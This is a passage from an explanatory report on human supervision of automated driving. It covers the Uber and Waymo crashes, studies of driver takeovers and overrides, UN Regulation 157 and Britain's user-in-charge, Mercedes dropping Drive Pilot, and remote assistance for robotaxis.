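The NTSB describes Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. But the programme had started playing before the car reached a public road, so if she was watching it, her attention did not fade gradually during the drive. It seems more likely that dozens of uneventful trips had persuaded her she didn't need to watch the road.

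### The cause and the criminal case

The NTSB, which does not assign blame, named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of testing.

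About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. The remaining driver had to log events on a tablet as well as watch the road, and no longer had a colleague who might notice a hazard or object to phone use. Supervisors rarely reviewed footage from the driver-facing cameras. Even so, the company caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, so it had reason to know that it could not rely on drivers to follow the rule. Arizona required no application from companies that tested with a person in the car, and still required none when the NTSB reported 20 months after the crash.

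Uber later restored the second crew member, abandoned action suppression and kept Volvo's safety systems switched on. It also installed a camera that triggers a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

Prosecutors charged only the driver. The attorney for another Arizona county reviewed the case because the local prosecutors had previously worked with Uber, and found no basis for holding the company criminally liable (Polk, 2019). In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* in the Arizona State Law Journal. The article classifies the car as Level 3, while the NTSB says Uber was aiming for Level 4. Neither label describes Vasquez's task, because a safety driver has to supervise continuously whatever level the developer is aiming for.

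In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) describes a dispute about what she was looking at. Her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the television programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She had earlier told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction at the time.

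The lawyers also argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by sending her out alone. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Because of the plea, no trial tested these accounts. If she was reading work messages, Uber might bear more of the responsibility, but the car would have been just as poorly supervised.

### A quick reaction in Mountain View

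Safety drivers can also cause crashes by intervening. In one of the earlier Uber incidents that the NTSB reviewed, the driver took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

A more serious crash occurred on El Camino Real in Mountain View on the morning of 19 October 2018. According to Waymo's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018), filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles, a Waymo minivan was driving itself at about 21 miles per hour when a car to its left began moving into its lane to get past a box truck that was blocking two lanes. The test driver took control "out of an abundance of caution" and started to move into the lane on the right, which a motorcyclist travelling at about 28 miles per hour had just entered to overtake. The motorcycle and the minivan's right rear corner collided, and the rider went to hospital with injuries.

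Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), a public statement about the crash, says that the driver was responding to what he thought would be a collision and did not see the motorcyclist. It adds that the software was tracking both vehicles and would have avoided the crash by slowing the car and moving it slightly within its lane.

Waymo does not explain in its statement how it ran the simulation behind this claim. Any such simulation depends on an assumption about how the other driver would have reacted if the minivan had stayed in its lane. The claim is plausible, because staying in the lane would have kept the minivan out of the motorcyclist's way. But Waymo had an interest in this conclusion, and it cites no independent test like the one Thatcham Research ran after the Tempe crash.

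Unlike Vasquez, the Waymo driver was watching, noticed a possible threat and acted quickly, but he did not know what was in the lane he was moving into. Most of the drivers who changed lanes in Gold and colleagues' simulator experiment also did not look over their shoulder first. To brake in his lane, he would have needed to know only what was directly behind him.

The crash also shows how statistics can omit harm caused by takeovers. Waymo's report records the minivan as being in conventional mode because the driver had already disengaged the automation, so a count of crashes in automated mode would leave this crash out.

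### When a takeover is worth the risk

Whether a driver should intervene depends on two probabilities. Let *p* be the chance, given what the driver sees, that the automation will crash if left alone, and let *q* be the chance that a hurried takeover will end in a crash. If both crashes would do the same harm, *H*, the expected harm is *pH* without a takeover and *qH* with one, so the driver should intervene when *p* is greater than *q*.

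Suppose drivers encounter 10,000 alarming-looking situations, the automation would mishandle 50 of them, and 1 per cent of takeovers go wrong. If drivers cannot tell which 50 those are, *p* is 0.5 per cent and *q* is 1 per cent, so they should never intervene.

Now suppose drivers can look for a cue, such as the car failing to slow for something in its path. The cue appears in 80 per cent of the bad situations and 2 per cent of the good ones. Drivers who take over only when they see the cue do so in 40 bad situations and 199 good ones, and about 2.4 of these 239 takeovers go wrong. They miss the other 10 bad situations, which all end in crashes.

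| Policy | Takeovers | Crashes by the automation | Crashes from takeovers | Total crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Always intervene | 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Intervene only on the cue | 239 | 10 | 2.4 | About 12 |

The cue helps because it separates situations where *p* is above *q* from those where *p* is below *q*. When the cue is present, *p* is 40 out of 239, or about 17 per cent, compared with 10 out of 9,761, or about 0.1 per cent, when it is absent.

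With these figures, acting on even a weaker cue is better than never intervening, as long as the cue is at least about twice as common in bad situations as in good ones. But a driver has to be watching to see it. If drivers missed the cue a third of the time, roughly the share of the trip that Vasquez spent looking down, there would be about 25 crashes instead of 12.

Acting on the same cue can become harmful as the automation improves, even though it makes an early test car safer. If the automation would mishandle only one of the 10,000 situations, never intervening would lead to one crash. Acting on the cue would lead to about two, because drivers would still take over in some 200 situations that the car could handle.

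The example assumes that all crashes do equal harm, that a successful takeover always avoids the crash, and that takeovers are equally risky in good and bad situations. All of these assumptions can be false in real cases. If the harms differ, the driver should multiply the probability of each crash by the harm it would do. A small chance of killing a pedestrian can then justify accepting a larger chance of a minor collision.

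A driver who waits to take over can be more certain that the automation is failing, but has less time to prevent a crash. Uber expected its drivers to intervene in an emergency only if a collision was imminent, when a takeover was least likely to work.

In Tempe, an attentive driver would have seen that a woman was walking into the car's path and that the car was not braking. The chance of a crash was high, and braking was probably much safer than doing nothing. In Mountain View, another car's lane change was weaker evidence that the automation would fail. If Waymo's simulation is right, *p* was low, but swerving into an unchecked lane made *q* high. The rule therefore has to apply to each possible action separately, since braking may be justified when swerving is not.

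### Why drivers override

Drivers sometimes override automation for reasons other than an expected crash. Nordhoff (2024), in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, both Level 2 systems, and identified 35 reasons why a driver or the system ended automated driving. Many concerned safety, including anticipated failure (138 mentions) and bad weather (75). Others included passengers' discomfort (28), unnatural driving by the car (22) and enjoyment of manual driving (17). Some drivers took over to avoid angering other road users.

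These numbers are a poor guide to how often each kind of override happens. Nordhoff counted a mention whenever two key terms appeared close together in a transcript, so a talkative interviewee could contribute several. She recruited participants through online communities, and 91 per cent of them were men. Drivers who anticipated a failure took over before finding out whether it would happen, so nobody knows how many of these overrides were needless, though at Level 2 taking over as a precaution is part of the driver's job.

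Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles*, offer an explanation for why drivers override automation when no emergency requires it. In a simulator, 48 people followed another vehicle past roadworks and could switch the automation on or off. Participants took over in 34 of 48 automated scenarios, or about 71 per cent. The car had a cautious and an aggressive driving style, and people overrode both.

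In the model that Zhong and colleagues use, distrust builds up until it reaches a driver's personal threshold. In simplified form,

*E*(*t*) = *E*(*t* − 1) + *dU*(*t*) + random variation,

where *E* is the accumulated evidence against the automation and *d* is how quickly the driver accumulates it. *U* combines the differences between the car's following distance and speed and those the driver would have chosen, together with any expected delay. The model contains no direct estimate of the chance of a crash, so a safe car with an unfamiliar style could still provoke a takeover.

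The model does not prove that distrust caused the takeovers. Zhong and colleagues fitted it to the same simulator drives, and participants had another reason to take control because they could earn a bonus for arriving within three minutes. In typical takeovers the car slowed sharply, and in a simulation of five following cars the disturbance spread backwards through the traffic. Zhong and colleagues also cite on-road data that suggest one voluntary takeover about every four miles. They propose reducing needless takeovers by training the automation to follow other cars more as its driver would.

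### When the car brakes or swerves

A sudden manoeuvre by the car may strengthen its driver's urge to intervene. In *Do you trust me?*, Britten, Johns and colleagues (2023) tested this with 36 people in a car that appeared to be Level 3 but was driven by an experimenter in the back seat. After about two hours on public roads, participants went to a test track, where a vehicle ahead moved or braked to reveal a cardboard box. Their car, travelling at about 45 miles per hour, either braked to a stop before the box or swerved round it, at a moderate 0.3 g.

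Only two people intervened, one in each condition, and both did so safely. But in the 34 cases with usable video, 37 per cent of participants in the braking condition and 27 per cent in the swerving condition reached for the steering wheel. Many people therefore prepared to act but did not override the car.

Participants knew that an experimenter had a second set of controls for use in an emergency, which may have reassured them. The sample was also small, and two interventions among 34 people are compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 20 per cent. Britten and colleagues cite a simulator study in which 15.7 to 25.5 per cent of drivers intervened when the car braked hard for a vehicle cutting in, and some of these interventions led to collisions. In another simulator study, more than half of the drivers intervened during minimal risk manoeuvres. The test-track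 result therefore doesn't establish that drivers will not intervene in a more violent emergency.

Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*, measured the harm that interference can cause. Their 48 participants steered a simulated car by hand at 60 km/h until a pedestrian, deer or vehicle entered the lane. The automation then had about one second to steer round the obstacle. For one group, the software ignored the driver's steering while the automation was active. In the other two groups, the driver could still influence the car, but the automation resisted, strongly in one group and weakly in the other. For each participant, the automation handled eight obstacles correctly and then had one unexpected fault.

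| Collisions when the automation: | Driver's steering ignored | Hard to override | Easy to override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered correctly | 0 of 128 | 6 of 128 | 29 of 128 |
| Failed to act | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Steered wrongly into oncoming traffic | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Easy overrides helped when the automation was wrong but caused many collisions when it was right. If we count only the automation's failures to act and treat the percentages as exact, the automation would have to fail in about 31 per cent of emergencies before easy overriding led to fewer collisions than ignoring the driver. This estimate is rough because only eight people in each group experienced that fault and the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

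The drivers in the 29 collisions may not have overridden the automation deliberately. Bhardwaj and colleagues had told participants to keep their hands on the wheel, and a startled driver who simply held it still could disrupt the manoeuvre. A design can therefore make intervention harmful even when the driver doesn't decide to intervene. Removing the driver's control would prevent this, but it would also remove the protection that drivers provided when the automation steered the wrong way.

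### Following the car's advice

A car could instead recommend an action and leave the decision to the driver. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, developed a model of when drivers follow such suggestions. They asked 315 people in China to rate the gains and losses from decisions about choosing a route, overtaking and avoiding a collision. If the car's suggestions are right with probability *a*, the value of a driver's choice is

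*aG* + (1 − *a*)*G*′,

where *G* is the perceived gain or loss if the suggestion is right and *G*′ is the perceived gain or loss if it is wrong. The best choice is the one with the highest value. This resembles the decision rule for takeovers, but it uses people's own ratings instead of crash counts, so a choice can be "optimal" in the model without being the safest.

Zhang, Hong and colleagues then ran two simulator studies with 54 participants each. When participants had more than 3.5 seconds to decide, their choices came close to the model's optimum. With less time, they made simple, cautious choices, such as always trying to avoid a collision, whatever the car suggested. An attentive driver in Tempe would have had 2 to 4 seconds, so advice from the car might have made little difference, but the instinct to avoid a collision would have been correct. The Waymo driver also tried to avoid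 a collision, but the manoeuvre he chose caused one.

The researchers also tried voice alarms that became more urgent as a driver's choices moved further from the optimum. Drivers made better choices but used somewhat more mental effort. Only eight people took part in the main trial, and four in a pilot that added visual cues.

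## Level 3 cars: the driver may look away but must return

Level 3 is a compromise between relying on a driver all the time and not relying on one at all. The person in the driver's seat may watch a film but has to take over when the car signals. In the takeover experiments, drivers often had to avoid a crash seconds after the request. Drivers have an easier job under the international rules for Level 3 cars, because the car must handle most hazards itself and stop if nobody responds.

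### What the car has to handle

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving "automated lane keeping systems", which steer and control speed for long periods without driver input. It came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty register lists 57 parties to it. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. Germany had already proposed a limit of 130 km/h in September 2020, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2020) records, and this took effect in January 2023. The higher limit applies only to cars that can change lanes by themselves while coming to a stop, so they can reach a hard shoulder instead of stopping in traffic.

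The system may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. It is off whenever the car starts, and the driver must switch it on deliberately. The driver must also be in the seat, belted and available to take over, and the car must have a working recorder that logs whether the driver or the system was in control. If one of these conditions lapses, the car must normally issue a takeover request at once.

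While it is on, the system has to handle every situation, including its own failures. It must be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed it operates at, so it would have to brake for the blocked lane in Gold and colleagues' simulator experiment. The requirements are weaker for some rarer hazards. For example, when the car is travelling at up to 60 km/h, the system must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it, but at higher speeds it only has to reduce the potential for a collision.

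### Ten seconds, then a stop

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the exit even if the driver never responds. For surprises such as roadworks, bad weather or a load that has fallen from a truck, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. The table shows what happens if the driver ignores a demand at 130 km/h.

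| Time since the request | What the car does | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual warning with a sound or vibration, and stops any film or game on its own screens | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Makes the warning more insistent and adds one the driver can feel | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Switches on the hazard lights and begins to stop | 361 m |
| About 19 s | Comes to a standstill | 524 m |

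The distances assume that the car keeps its speed for the first 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², normally the intended maximum for this manoeuvre under the regulation. At 60 km/h, the car would need only about 200 metres. It may also slow down while it waits for the driver.

Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time that Zhang and colleagues calculated, but some drivers take longer. The regulation requires the car to stop if the driver does not respond in time, so a slow response causes a needless stop rather than an immediate crash. That stop can still be dangerous, particularly if a slower system that cannot change lanes leaves the car stationary in a motorway lane. A severe fault is a bigger problem because the car may begin to stop immediately, and the regulation allows for the system no longer meeting all its requirements.

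### Checking that someone is available

A car can hand over control only to a driver who is present and awake. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the belt, the car has to issue a takeover request. It also has to look for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate head or body movements, or use of the controls. If it hasn't detected at least two of these signs in the last 30 seconds, it gives a warning, and if the driver doesn't react within 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request.

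If a driver falls asleep just after passing the checks, the car could drive on for 30 seconds before the warning, 15 more before the request and another 10 before it begins to stop. At 130 km/h, it would travel about 2 kilometres in those 55 seconds. The system is still driving during that time, so the delay matters mainly if the system encounters something it can't handle.

Blinking and head movements show that a person is awake, but not that they know what is happening on the road. So when a driver responds to a takeover request by taking hold of the wheel, the regulation allows the system to switch off only once it confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road ahead or the mirrors. This check would catch someone who grabs the wheel while still looking at a phone, but not drivers like those in Victor and colleagues' test-track study, who looked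 straight at an obstacle and hit it.

### When the driver overrides the car

According to the introduction to Regulation 157, the driver can override the system at any time, but the detailed rules set conditions. To override the steering, the driver must turn the wheel hard enough and long enough to rule out an accidental nudge, and the threshold depends on whether the driver is attentive. The driver can override the speed control by braking harder than the system does. If the driver presses a pedal without holding the wheel, the system stays on and issues a takeover request.

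The car may also weaken or ignore a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. During an emergency manoeuvre, it may delay switching off until the danger has passed. A rule like this might have prevented the Mountain View crash, in which the Waymo driver steered towards a motorcyclist whom the software was tracking. But if a driver swerves to avoid something the car's sensors have missed, and the sensors detect a vehicle in the next lane, the car could block a manoeuvre the driver has good reason to make. Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same trade-off in their steering experiment.

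### The British "user-in-charge"

Regulation 157 sets requirements for the car and leaves the driver's legal duties to each country. Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a legal role, the "user-in-charge", for someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it while an authorised self-driving feature is controlling it. The Act's test, which doesn't use the SAE levels, is whether the car can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately.

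While the feature is driving, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives. If the car speeds or runs a red light, the user has committed no offence. The immunity does not cover duties unrelated to driving, such as insuring the car. It ends when the user takes control or when the time allowed by a takeover request runs out, even if the user has not taken over. The car must still be able to deal safely with a user who fails to respond.

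The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission recommended this arrangement in their 2022 final report. They did not want to require users to monitor the road, because research shows that people are bad at passive monitoring. Such a requirement would punish people for failing at something they cannot do reliably. Responding to a request is more realistic, since the car can use sound, light and vibration to make the request hard to miss. It also sets a clear moment when legal responsibility returns to the human.

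The commissions therefore expected less of the user than SAE International, which expects a Level 3 user to react to a burst tyre without being asked. They wanted a self-driving car to be safe even if the user responds only to a clear and timely request. This avoids having to list every cue that a user ought to notice, a problem they had raised in 2018. However, it requires more of the manufacturer, whose car has to cope with the burst tyre until the user responds.

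Much of the Act depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, private drivers in Britain cannot yet rely on the immunity in late 2026.

### Driving assessors who kept watching

Some people will keep watching the road even when the law allows them to stop. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) studied eight professionals who train driving examiners for the Dutch licensing authority. The trainers sat in the back of a modified Renault Espace, behind a partition with a screen that showed the road ahead. They had a dummy steering wheel and pedals, and pressed two buttons to switch the simulated automation on or off. A professional driver in the front drove the car through real traffic jams on Dutch roads.

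The researchers told the eight assessors that they could take their eyes off the road while the system was on, but most kept checking the mirrors and the traffic. One briefly looked at his phone. During sessions that averaged 73 minutes, the assessors received 88 takeover requests, 34 of them urgent, and took over another 43 times without a request.

The assessors often took over early for reasons that had little to do with danger. The simulated system drove cautiously and left large gaps, and several assessors took over to keep up with the traffic or avoid irritating other drivers. One said he would want a driving-test candidate to do the same. The assessors also wanted to know why the car had issued a takeover request. When they could see no cause, they looked for one, and some wondered whether they had missed something. A display showing "tunnel ahead" or "motorcycle on the right" would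 have spared them part of this search.

The experiment gave the assessors several reasons to stay alert. They received about nine requests an hour, so watching continuously may have been easier than repeatedly putting down a book. They also had to describe their thoughts aloud, and they had to take over at motorway exits, which may account for some of the 43 unprompted takeovers. The four experimenters triggered requests differently. Two more often let situations such as a large gap develop, and their participants took over unprompted more often.

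A language model sorted the assessors' comments into themes, and a researcher checked the quotations against the recordings. There were only eight participants, so the frequencies are weak evidence about assessors in general and even weaker evidence about ordinary drivers. One participant attributed his alertness to his profession, and another expected ordinary drivers to check their mirrors less often. The Nottingham commuters spent most of the automated period looking away from the road, which suggests that this expectation was right.

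Bazilinskyy and colleagues nevertheless treat the assessors' behaviour as a standard for learners. They propose that candidates should show they can supervise the system before being allowed to stop, much as pilots learn to fly by hand before they use an advanced autopilot. This would test whether someone has the skills to take over, but not whether they will still be ready after months of uneventful journeys. Bazilinskyy and colleagues acknowledge that a 30-minute Dutch driving test is too short to reveal complacency.

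### Researchers who overrode a car that was coping

Experts in automation also override it when they don't need to. *What Makes Conditional Automation Drivers Decide to Intervene?* (Muslim, Abe and colleagues, 2024) tested 23 researchers from the Japan Automobile Research Institute, who worked in fields such as automotive engineering, human factors and psychology. In a simulator, a Level 3 car approached a stopped vehicle on a residential street and had to use the opposite lane to pass it. Each participant experienced 12 versions of this situation. Participants knew the car would never ask them to take over, but they didn't know it could handle every version.

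The researchers overrode the car in 57 of 276 cases, or 21 per cent. In another 108 cases they wanted to but did not, so they felt an urge to intervene about 60 per cent of the time. The number of overrides depended heavily on oncoming traffic.

| Oncoming traffic | What the car did | Overrides |
|---|---|---|
| None nearby | Slowed down and passed without stopping | 8 of 92 |
| Close together, 3 seconds apart | Stopped and waited for a gap | 15 of 92 |
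| Far away, with a 24-second gap | Stopped and waited for a larger gap | 34 of 92 |

The researchers intervened most when an oncoming vehicle was far away. Some doubted that the car had detected the vehicle, and some complained that the display did not show it. Others thought the car was too slow or too cautious. During the same manoeuvre, some participants intervened because the car was too far from the stopped vehicle and others because it was too close.

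Muslim and colleagues conclude that participants took over because they thought the car was driving unsafely, not because they wanted to do something riskier. Their data only partly support this. Participants raised many safety concerns, but human drivers also moved sideways faster than the system in most scenarios, and some said they would take over because the car was too hesitant. Muslim and colleagues recommend giving the automation flexible safety margins like those of human drivers. That would probably reduce overrides, but it could make the car less safe. Showing the distant vehicle on the display would address one complaint without changing how the car drives.

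These participants were familiar with automation but still overrode the car when it was handling the situation. Each scenario was short and the session lasted about two hours, so boredom and habit had little time to develop. The researchers had also told participants they could intervene whenever they felt the need, which may have prompted some of the overrides. The residential setting also limits the findings, because Regulation 157 excludes roads with pedestrians and unseparated oncoming traffic. On a motorway, drivers would have fewer occasions to second-guess the car.

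### Who is driving?

When a car offers several levels of automation, the driver must also know which one is on. For *Who's in charge?* (2020), Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues had 20 drivers spend about 90 minutes near San Francisco in a Volvo that seemed to have both a Level 2 and a Level 4 mode. A hidden driver in the back seat controlled the car in the Level 4 mode. The researchers had explained both modes beforehand, orally and in writing, but only two of the 20 drivers, the 10 per cent mentioned earlier, described their responsibilities correctly in interviews after the drive.

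Not all of the other 18 were dangerously confused. Most participants felt responsible in both modes, often because they were sitting in the driver's seat or could switch the system off. At Level 4, that mistake loses them some of the benefit of automation but does not make them less attentive. Feeling free of responsibility at Level 2 is more dangerous, and some participants leaned that way because the car steered, accelerated and braked so well that they thought they were not needed. The interviews also mixed moral with practical responsibility, so a person could know that the car was driving and still feel answerable for it.

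Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, observed what drivers did as well as what they believed. Sixteen people drove a similar Volvo on a highway in Gothenburg, where Level 2 was always available and Level 3 only on certain stretches. Five took their hands off the wheel at Level 2, although the researchers had told them to keep holding it. Three kept their hands on the wheel at Level 3, where they could let go. Some of the five may have been testing the system rather than confusing it with Level 3, since in two cases their hands hovered next to the wheel.

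After their first takeover request, three people were unsure which mode they were in. Two of them had expected the car to return to Level 2, which they had been using before Level 3, but it had switched to manual driving. Under Regulation 157, when the driver switches the system off, the car may not change automatically to another mode that keeps steering or controlling the speed. The rule gives drivers one consistent outcome to learn, but a driver who does not know it could let go of the wheel, believing that the car is still steering. All three cases happened at the first request, so a practice handover might prevent most of this confusion. Kim and colleagues tested drivers for only about 45 minutes, which is too short to show whether people learn the modes or develop bad habits.

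### The rise and withdrawal of Drive Pilot

Mercedes-Benz sold the best-known Level 3 system, Drive Pilot. Germany's vehicle authority approved it in late 2021, and it reached Nevada and California in 2023, according to the Chinese technology report 快科技's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026). American buyers could get it on the S-Class saloon and the electric EQS.

Mercedes's Level 3 system rarely let drivers take their eyes off the road. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that the American version worked only on certain highways, in clear daylight and at up to 40 miles per hour. Owners had to buy the hardware and then pay $2,500 a year. In Germany the option cost several thousand euros, and Génération-NT's *Mercedes-Benz suspend sa conduite autonome de niveau 3 sur la Classe S* adds that the car also needed another vehicle in front of it. The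 system was so restricted that it was useful mainly in daytime motorway jams.

In January 2026 Mercedes launched a revised S-Class without Drive Pilot, and later dropped the system from the revised EQS too. A spokesperson said the company did not want to offer a system with little benefit for customers. Jacobs also points to a supply problem, since Mercedes had ended its contract with Luminar, which made the car's laser sensor, because Luminar had not met its terms. Génération-NT mentions weak demand and the cost of getting approval country by country.

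Other manufacturers have also retreated from Level 3. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite reports that BMW would remove it from the revised 7 Series and that Stellantis had shelved its own programme. They summarise the manufacturers' reasons as low demand, expensive hardware and the narrow conditions in which the systems work. Bazilinskyy and colleagues believe that problems with takeovers also contributed, which is plausible because frequent requests to take over make a system less attractive. But the manufacturers' stated reasons are commercial, so the withdrawals are weak evidence that drivers of Level 3 cars failed to take over safely.

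By November 2026, Mercedes had decided to skip Level 3 rather than just pause it. Its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, said the company had introduced Level 3 before it was useful to customers, according to Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving*. Mercedes plans to improve its Level 2 system and offer Level 4 in production cars some time after 2030. It is testing Level 4 robotaxis based on the S-Class in Abu Dhabi, according to 快科技.

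### Should manufacturers skip Level 3?

One argument for skipping Level 3 is that drivers are most useful as a backup when they know what is happening, but the main attraction of Level 3 is that they need not know. Another is that the manufacturer has to build most of a Level 4 system anyway. Under Regulation 157, the car has to avoid collisions, detect when it is reaching its limits and stop if the driver doesn't take over when asked. Once a car can do all this and pull onto the hard shoulder, relying on the driver adds confusion and interruptions but little safety. Bryan Reimer objects to the narrow range of ability that Level 3 requires, but this objection applies less and less to cars that meet the newer rules, because they are getting closer to Level 4.

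Defenders of Level 3 can reply that a gradual approach lets manufacturers start where driving is simplest. The introduction to Regulation 157 describes the regulation as a first step, and regulators have since allowed higher speeds and lane changes. When Mercedes paused Drive Pilot, its chief executive, Ola Källenius, said that the company's improved Level 2 and Level 3 systems shared the same foundations and would converge within two to three years. Burzer's later remarks suggest that Mercedes no longer expects to sell that intermediate product, but they do not show that the shared technology was wasted.

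Regulators have not abandoned Level 3 either. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The forum's officials expect it to take effect in January 2027, CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* reports. Under the regulation, manufacturers must make a documented case that their system poses no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) records a proposal to exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new rules from Regulation 157, which would give manufacturers two routes to approval for such systems.

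Supporters of skipping Level 3 also tend to overlook the drawbacks of relying on Level 2 in the meantime. Until Level 4 arrives, Mercedes customers will use a Level 2 system that can drive from door to door, through junctions and traffic lights, while they supervise it. This avoids having to call back a driver who has stopped watching, but it requires drivers to continuously monitor a system that seldom fails, which people also do badly. The better the Level 2 system becomes, the more drivers will be tempted to treat it as Level 3. A car that takes over driving completely in a motorway jam, and gives clear notice before handing back control, may be safer than one that drives everywhere but relies on its driver to notice every mistake.

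Level 4 would not end handovers in private cars. If a car can drive itself only on motorways, its owner still has to take the wheel at the exit. But unlike in a Level 3 car, an owner who is asleep or absorbed in work can safely ignore the request to take over.

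## Robotaxis: no driver in the car, but people at a distance

Robotaxi passengers never receive a takeover request, so the car has to reach a safe stop by itself. Human help comes from a distant operations centre.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the leading American service. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), each week in February 2026 its 3,000 vehicles drove more than four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides, with about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time. That is about one assistant for every 43 vehicles, and about 34 rides for each hour that an assistant works. One person could not supervise that many cars at once, and Waymo does not ask its assistants to do so.

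### One request for help

The most detailed public account of this work comes from a US Senate inquiry. On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote staff do, and his office published the replies. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that remote staff at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, can only give a truck information or advice. If nobody answers a truck's request, it makes itself safe, for example by pulling off the freeway.

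Waymo's reply describes the process more fully. Suppose a removal van blocks most of a street. The car's software sends a request for help, sometimes even when it could go on unaided, and keeps control of the car while it waits. Waymo's system passes the request to an available assistant certified for that type of question. The assistant looks at the scene and answers the question or suggests a path round the van. The software then checks the suggestion against what the sensors detect, and can follow, delay or reject it. In one example, a car waited before taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. The assistant then returns to a pool and waits for a request from another car.

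The exchange takes seconds on average, and Waymo says the software usually resolves the question before the answer arrives. Assistants play no part in avoiding collisions, so if a child runs out from behind the van, the car has to brake by itself.

Waymo says it has never used remote driving on the road. It has a tool that would let a specialist move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but by February 2026 staff had used it only in training. Tesla lets its operators take direct control of a stopped car as a last resort and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Remote driving can clear a blocked lane without waiting for someone to collect the car, but it makes the operator's view and the network delay much more important.

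Passengers can do very little. Tesla riders can ask to speak to an operator. The company's Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, also has an emergency button that stops the car and connects the rider to one, according to Centrum.cz's *Tesla Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály a přesto už jezdí po ulicích* (2026). At Waymo, a specialist team in the United States talks to riders and police after a crash and arranges towing. Police and firefighters can call a hotline, but they sometimes have to move a stranded car themselves.

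### What the companies kept secret

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that none of the seven companies told Markey how often remote staff help their cars. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that it was not material, because the software resolves most requests alone. This is a weak argument, since Waymo also credits remote assistance with helping it to expand safely. But some requests only seek confirmation, so a high number would not prove that the cars depend on people, as Markey suggests it would. It would be more useful to know how often a human's answer changed what the car did, which Markey also asked and the companies did not provide.

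Waymo disclosed that about half of its assistants work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office considers this a safety risk and found that no other company in the inquiry used staff abroad. Waymo says it trains these assistants in American road rules and gives the most complex cases to staff in the United States.

All seven companies said their software would reject dangerous advice. Markey's office doubts this because a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information, a case the NTSB investigated. The software can probably reject a path that would hit a cyclist, because its sensors detect the cyclist. It is less able to reject a wrong answer about what a scene means, since it may have sent the request because it could not interpret the scene.

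### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out the traffic lights across a third of San Francisco, Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) reports. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, but the software sometimes also asked a remote assistant to confirm this choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers and added to the congestion.

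Suppose 20 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day there are 10 requests a minute, and cars rarely wait. If a power cut raises the number to 60, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After ten minutes, 200 requests are waiting, and a new one will take five minutes to reach an assistant. A small staff is enough only if cars in different places need help at different times.

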